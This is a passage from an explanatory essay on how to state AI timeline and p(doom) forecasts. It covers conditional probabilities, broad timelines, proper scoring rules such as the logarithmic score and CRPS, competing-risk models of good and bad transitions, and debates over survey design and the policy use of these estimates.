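The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. For it to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is also approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions, and the panelist in the middle on one may not be in the middle on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

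The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives in the 22nd century, never arrives, or arrives but fails to convince most of the panel. However that 20% is divided, the experts' 90th percentile does not fall in this century, so a central 80% interval for them cannot end before 2100. Their median can still be calculated, because "never" counts as later than every date, but a mean cannot, because "never" has no numerical value. The survey on AI and subjective experience handled this problem well by including a direct question about the probability that such systems would never exist.

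Other conditions are easier to overlook, such as the HLMI question's assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026, the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there wouldn't be any.

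To turn a conditional forecast into an overall prediction, a forecaster has to include the cases that the condition leaves out. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. A newspaper that printed "60%" without the condition would quote the forecaster's number accurately but give readers the wrong impression of the overall chance.

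### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should have *broad* timelines, which spread probability over a wide range of dates, rather than pick a side in the usual debate between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

He argues mainly from disagreement. Intelligent, well-informed people who have studied the question for years give very different dates. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, yet between equals that happens half the time. These people also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

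Ord adds that most of the experts themselves have broad probability distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably, and Ord thinks averaging them would be reasonable. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord suspects that some of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution, in which case both sides can be right. Those who worry about AI talk about the next few years because a transition then would matter so much, while more cautious commentators talk about the 2030s and 2040s because a transition is more likely then.

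*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from five kinds of expert. Every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years, and AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. None of the groups seemed especially reliable, so the review concluded that their forecasts could not settle whether AGI would arrive early.

Some forecasters have better records than others, which is a good reason not to treat them all as equals. But those records cover a short period of unusually fast change, so they justify a moderate adjustment at most. Experts also influence one another, which weakens the case for following a majority but doesn't make a narrow distribution of dates any more reasonable.

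A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland work together but publish separate forecasts. If they couldn't persuade each other, the reader saw little point in studying either forecast. Another reader replied that the disagreement was interesting because it gave some idea of how much forecasts based on the same evidence can differ.

Averaging conflicting forecasts can produce a median year that none of the forecasters considers likely. Suppose one expert is 80% sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2027 and 2033, and another is 80% sure that it will arrive between 2035 and 2075. Weighting them equally gives an 80% interval from about 2028 to the 2060s and a median of about 2034, which falls in the gap between their ranges. When a broad distribution combines conflicting views, the median may be the least useful number to publish.

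A broad timeline still has to be updated when the evidence changes. Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, but he wrote before METR's report on Anthropic. His estimate now looks low compared with the forecasts that Kokotajlo and even Erdil gave in November, although they were forecasting a somewhat different event. Ord's argument supports using a broad distribution, but it doesn't justify the particular probabilities he chose.

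The most practical worry about broad timelines is that they are too safe. A forecaster who says "between 3 and 100 years" will hardly ever look wrong, and could have said it without knowing anything about AI. If forecasters are not penalised for vagueness, a broad timeline is no evidence of good judgement.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Vague forecasts lose points if people score them properly. The best single date to give depends on the scoring rule. If only the exact year earns a reward, the best answer is the mode of the forecaster's probability distribution. If the forecaster loses a point for every year of error, it is the median, and if the penalty is the square of the error, it is the mean. None of these rules gives the forecaster a reason to reveal the rest of the distribution.

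Asking forecasters for a probability isn't enough, because some scoring rules reward them for overstating their certainty. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability *q* earns *q* points if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 27% chance, as Kokotajlo did for TED-AI by 2028, would expect to earn 0.27*q* + 0.73(1 − *q*) points. This is highest when *q* is zero, so they would expect to score best by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

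*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a *strictly proper* scoring rule as one that gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state the distribution they actually believe. The oldest such rule is probably the Brier score, which weather forecasters adopted in 1950. It penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

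The *logarithmic score* came soon afterwards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who ten years later gave the world "1978" without any probability attached. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else. If the forecaster believes *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

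*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. For someone who believes 27%, exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse:

| Stated probability | Score if TED-AI arrives by 2028 | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| 27% | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.58 |
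| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.81 |

In a 2025 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Now that AI has solved one, an expert who said 81% gets a logarithmic score of −0.21, and one who said 30% gets −1.20. Someone who had said 0% would score minus infinity, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes of any completely confident forecast that turns out wrong, and no later success could make up for it. Anyone who names a single year and means it literally takes this risk, because they give every other year a probability of 0%.

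The logarithmic score of a date forecast depends only on the probability given to the year that occurs. If AGI arrives in 2033, a forecaster who put 4% on 2033 and the rest on 2032 gets the same score as one who put 4% on 2033 and the rest on 2090, though many people would think the first did better.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, gives credit for being close. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecaster's running total, the probability that AGI has arrived by time *x*. Once it arrives, at time *y*, everyone can see what the running total should have been: 0 before *y* and 1 from then on. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two over all times:

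CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*}]² d*x*

The term 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 if *x* is at or after *y* and 0 otherwise. The score is measured in years, and lower is better. For someone who names one date with certainty, the score is the number of years by which they were wrong.

The table applies it to the invented forecaster from the beginning, whose mode was 2027 and median 2030, and to two people who are each completely certain of one of those years, counting the gap at the end of each year up to 2045.

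| AGI arrives in | Invented forecaster's distribution | Certain of 2027 | Certain of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2033 | 2.0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2040 | 5.3 | 13 | 10 |

The distribution scores better than "2030" in all three cases and worse than "2027" only if AGI arrives in 2027. Extremely vague forecasts also score badly. If AGI arrives in 2027, someone who spread their probability evenly over the next hundred years would have a penalty of about 15 by this measure, six times the invented forecaster's.

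The sum needs a final year, agreed in advance, because forecasters may give some chance that AGI will never arrive. If it does arrive, a forecaster who gave "never" a 10% chance has a gap of at least 0.1 in every later year, and over an unlimited future those small penalties add up to infinity. The rule still rewards honesty about every date before the final year.

One commenter on the August update argued that probabilities for an unprecedented event were meaningless, since nobody knows what distribution the event comes from. But a forecast can be scored without knowing that distribution. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes forecasting as a game in which a person quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the person receives a penalty. The incentive to be honest depends only on what the person believes. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020)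 likewise says that one can use such a rule without believing that a true distribution exists.

AGI will arrive at most once, so a single score is mostly luck. If it arrives in 2027, someone who was certain of that year will beat every careful forecaster in the table. Scores become informative over dozens of questions, so forecasters also need to give probabilities for nearer events, such as benchmark results, revenue and the speed of AI research, and publish them before the answers are known. Even then, a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their score, and a forecaster who mainly wants attention will still do better by naming one memorable year.

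## How to state the date and the outcome together

A timeline covers only the date. For the outcome, people who worry about AI often give a *p(doom)*, their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Listeners interpret these numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist.

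### What a bare p(doom) leaves out

People who quote a p(doom) seldom say which catastrophe they mean. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, but the exact list varies. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, gave separate figures, which appear in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*:

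| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, now or some day later | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano could truthfully give any of these four numbers as his p(doom). He thinks about half of takeovers would leave most people alive, at least for the first ten years. He also gives a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars.

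Forecasters can't always combine separate figures like these into one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats collapse, disempowerment and extinction as different endpoints and warns against calculating their joint probability as if they were independent. If a forecaster gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is between 5% (if all three always happen together) and 15% (if no two ever do).

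The period that each probability covers also matters. Three of Christiano's figures cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His 22% figure for takeover has no end date, and 7 of those percentage points are for takeover by a later system that the first AIs build.

A p(doom) may also be conditional on superintelligence arriving. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, could state their p(doom) as either "20%" or "8% from superintelligence that arrives by 2040".

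The transition the forecaster has in mind also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, reports two more of their medians for 2100, a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed and a 2.75% chance that the world economy would have grown by more than 15% in a single year. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI, their probability of extinction given AGI was about 0.5%. If it could do so only after explosive growth, their probability given that growth was about 14%. These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions, but they show that the same forecasters could sound calm or alarmed depending on the condition.

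Forecasts of outcomes are also conditional on policy. In a forum exchange, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He added that it wasn't clear what "no effort" meant. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that one can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but that AI has no such baseline, because companies do some safety work anyway to make their products controllable.

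### Outcomes that compete

A forecast of both date and outcome has to allow for the transition going well before it can go badly. Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when patients can die of more than one cause. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, define a *competing risk* as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. A heart patient who dies of cancer, for example, can no longer die of heart disease.

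Ignoring the competing risk makes the event of interest look too likely. Austin and colleagues studied patients hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario. When they treated patients who died of other causes as if they had dropped out of the study, they estimated a 43.0% chance of cardiovascular death within five years, which would apply only if nobody died of anything else. When they accounted for the other deaths properly, the estimate was 36.8%.

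For AI, let *T* be the date of the transition and *D* the way it turns out, good or bad. ("Good" here includes the mediocre futures between utopia and ruin, which a forecaster could treat as a third outcome.) The probability that a bad transition has happened by time *t* is its *cumulative incidence*:

*C*(*t*) = Pr(*T* ≤ *t*, *D* = bad) = ∫₀ᵗ *b*(*s*) *S*(*s*) d*s*

The term *b*(*s*) is the hazard of a bad transition, the rate at which one happens at time *s* if there has been no transition yet. *S*(*s*) is the probability that neither a good nor a bad transition has happened by time *s*. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* describes the calculation as first finding the chance of having avoided every competing event up to each point, then finding the chance of the event of interest at that point.

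If the hazard is 3% a year for a good transition and 1% a year for a bad one, the chance of no transition in ten years is e^(−0.04 × 10), or 67%. The remaining 33% is the chance of a transition, and a quarter of that is the chance of a bad one, because the bad hazard is a quarter of the total.

| Years from now | Good transition | Bad transition | Neither | Bad transition, ignoring good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
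| 10 | 25% | 8% | 67% | 10% |
| 25 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 22% |
| 50 | 65% | 22% | 14% | 39% |
| 100 | 74% | 25% | 2% | 63% |
| Eventually | 75% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

This forecaster's p(doom) is 8% over ten years and 25% over all time. The argument that any constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe inevitable assumes that the risk continues forever. In this model a good transition ends the risk, so catastrophe is not inevitable, as the last column shows. That depends on the good outcome being permanent. If people could safely build one superintelligence and then lose control of the next, the risk would continue after the first transition.

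Austin and colleagues also found that heart patients with cancer were less likely to die of heart disease, with a ratio of 0.82 on the measure that reflects overall incidence. But cancer had almost no association with the rate of cardiac death among patients who were still alive (a ratio of 0.96). Many of the patients with cancer died of something else first, which is easy to misread as cancer protecting the heart.

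A p(doom) can also fall while the yearly risk of a bad outcome before a transition stays the same. If the hazard of a good transition rises from 3% to 4% a year and the hazard of a bad one stays at 1%, the eventual chance of a bad transition falls from 25% to 20%. A forecaster who publishes both hazards lets readers see which one has changed.

### When the risk depends on the date

In the table above, an early transition is no more likely to go badly than a late one. Most people who want to delay AI disagree with that. Suppose instead that the total hazard is still 4% a year, but that 40% of transitions in the first decade go badly and only 15% of later ones do. The eventual chance of a bad transition is then

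0.40 × 33% + 0.15 × 67% ≈ 23%

If governments halve the total hazard during the first decade, from 4% to 2% a year, the chance of a transition in that decade falls to 18%. The eventual chance of a bad transition becomes 0.40 × 18% + 0.15 × 82%, or about 20%.

A ten-year slowdown prevents about a sixth of the bad transitions. The benefit looks much larger in the first decade alone, when the chance of a bad transition falls from 13% to 7%. Much of that reduction is postponement, because some of the delayed transitions still go badly later.

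The benefit of delay comes entirely from the assumption that the share of bad transitions falls as the years pass, even while AI development is slower. Other assumptions give different results:

| Share of transitions that go badly | Normal pace | First decade's hazard halved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% at any date | 25% | 25% |
| 40% for ten years, then 15% | 23% | 20% |
| 40% until AI has made ten years' progress at the normal pace, then 15% | 23% | 23% |
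| 15% for ten years, then 40% | 32% | 35% |

In the third row, researchers learn to make AI safe only by working with more advanced AI, so slowing AI slows their safety work equally. The fourth row could describe a world in which computing power piles up during the slowdown and whoever builds AI later does so with less care. Two people could agree on every date and still disagree about a pause because they have different rows in mind.

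### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, but they do object to governments using the results, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They think a forecaster could persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or good judgement, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

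Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. People have suggested comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model of technology and governance.

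That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record wouldn't help. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Such events are so rare, and the penalty for overstating their probability so small, that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

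Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also push estimates up, because its penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the mean of their beliefs. Reporting the mean isn't an error, though it may be well above the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

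Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000.

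The thought experiment is less convincing against the probabilities that people in AI safety usually give. It shows that nobody can detect the difference between 1% and one in a million. But if a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events whose true probability is 1%, about one will happen instead of ten, and people will notice. The objection about comparisons still applies, because it would be hard to find a hundred events similar enough to an AI catastrophe.

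Governments that decline to state a probability still imply one when they make policy. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A government that rejects it purely because of the expense is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities for unique events when making policy.

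Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be so confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and thought policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

### What the tournament can and can't show

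Narayanan and Kapoor consider the XPT the best exercise of its kind and still find its results too scattered to use:

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anyone's forecasts deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because earlier research found that training in forecasting matters more than knowledge of the subject.

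By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and these don't support that preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Superforecasters did worse on AI, where they had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about progress. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend.

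The experts' higher estimates of extinction may still be wrong. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a government can't use track records to decide whose p(doom) to trust, but it also removes their reason for leaning towards the lower numbers.

Conditional forecasts are more useful because people can test part of them sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

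In an invented example, both groups think there is a 30% chance that an AI company will lose control of a model for a week by 2030. The concerned group's current estimate is 20%. If it would raise that to 35% after such an incident, it has to lower it to about 14% if there is none, because the two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 20%. The sceptics would go up to 0.3% or down to about 0.04%. Even after an incident, the groups' estimates would differ by more than a factor of 100, but readers would know how much of the disagreement the incident could settle. Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions for a more practical reason. A 20% chance of some event is little help to officials who want to know whether a particular policy would change it.

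A forecaster should also give a range and explain what produces it. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 20% whatever researchers discover. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 39% risk. Both have a p(doom) of 20%, but only the second would greatly value an experiment that revealed which case was true. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a mean estimate of about 1.6% for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but calls such means "misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

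### When a share of opinions becomes a probability

Even a carefully designed survey can produce a probability that none of its respondents gave. The first LEAP report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a figure Bouchard objected to, but the 23% was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose "rapid".

The share a panelist expects can be far from the probability she believes. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. This is her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalised squared errors. If the penalty had been proportional to the error, her best answer would have been 20%. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one later said he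 had, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the published figures.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. This is a good reason to ask about the votes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question. The institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

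Bouchard had also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slowest had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and there was no option for less progress. Murphy replied that "best match" covered slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for their timelines for the rapid scenario.

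Forecasts of outcomes can be confused in the same way. Among optimistic AI researchers, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A careless headline writer could report this as a 48% chance of disaster.

### Acting before the uncertainty goes away

Ord thinks broad uncertainty should change what people do, and he worries that ministers will treat it as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, because it will probably last until AI's effects arrive, and by then only the crudest responses will be left.

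He mainly recommends hedging, which means preparing for an early transition more than its probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for it. He wants governments, universities and charities to hedge much more. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, neglecting projects that take five or ten years. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have an effect, so he thinks a book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

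One reader agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people should focus on short ones. The reader argued that early scenarios are more dangerous and that fewer people are working on them now, so each person can make more of a difference. A world like the present one is also easier to plan for, and work aimed at an early transition is usually still useful if the transition comes late.

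Much of this disagreement comes from the probabilities. Suppose one project helps only if the transition comes within five years and another helps only if it comes later. With Ord's 20% chance of an early transition, the first project has to do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the second does in its own to be the better choice (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and at 50% the first project only has to do slightly more good than the second. If the first project would also do half as much good as the second in the late scenario, the factor of four at Ord's 20% falls to two. So Ord could accept all of the reader's reasons and still recommend a PhD to some students.

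Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for several scenarios instead of choosing the best single date. They also argue that preparing too early can do real harm. Premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They favour measures that are useful under almost any timeline, such as training officials to test AI systems.

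For other measures, they match the response to the evidence. Security rules should respond to what AI can do in tests, before anyone releases it. Help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, but governments have to set up the benefit systems years earlier. Their triggers for reconsidering longer timelines include AI automating most AI research and AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

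Sarma and colleagues warn against turning these triggers into automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. This is a reasonable worry, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. A government could instead promise to hold a review within a month of the trigger and publish its decision, without committing to a particular response in advance.

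A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can complete projects that take a person four weeks, and needs 18 months to pass the law. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it will double 4.5 times in that time, or grow about 23-fold. The government would have to start work on the law when AI can complete tasks that take a person about one working day.

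### A model forecast

An invented forecaster who accepts the date-dependent model, with 40% of transitions going badly in the first decade and 15% later, could publish this:

> As of 1 January 2027, the transition to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will probably not happen by the end of 2036 but probably will by the end of 2050. The median date is 2044, and the 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2084. The transition turns out badly if, within ten years of that AI's arrival, AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from people. Every other result counts as good, including mediocre ones. By the end of 2036, there is a 20% chance of a transition that turns out well, a 13% chance of one that turns out badly and a 67% chance of no transition. Over all time, the chance of a bad transition is 23%. These figures assume that no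 other disaster stops AI development and that nobody deliberately slows it. The yearly rates behind them are judgements, and halving or doubling the shares of transitions that go badly would change the 23% to 12% or 46%. If governments halved the yearly chance of a transition until the end of 2036, and safety research continued at its present speed, the 23% would fall to 20%. There is a 35% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will succeed at least 80% of the time on software projects that take a person a month. If one does, the chance of a transition by the end of 2036 rises from 33% to 50%. If none does, it falls to 24%.
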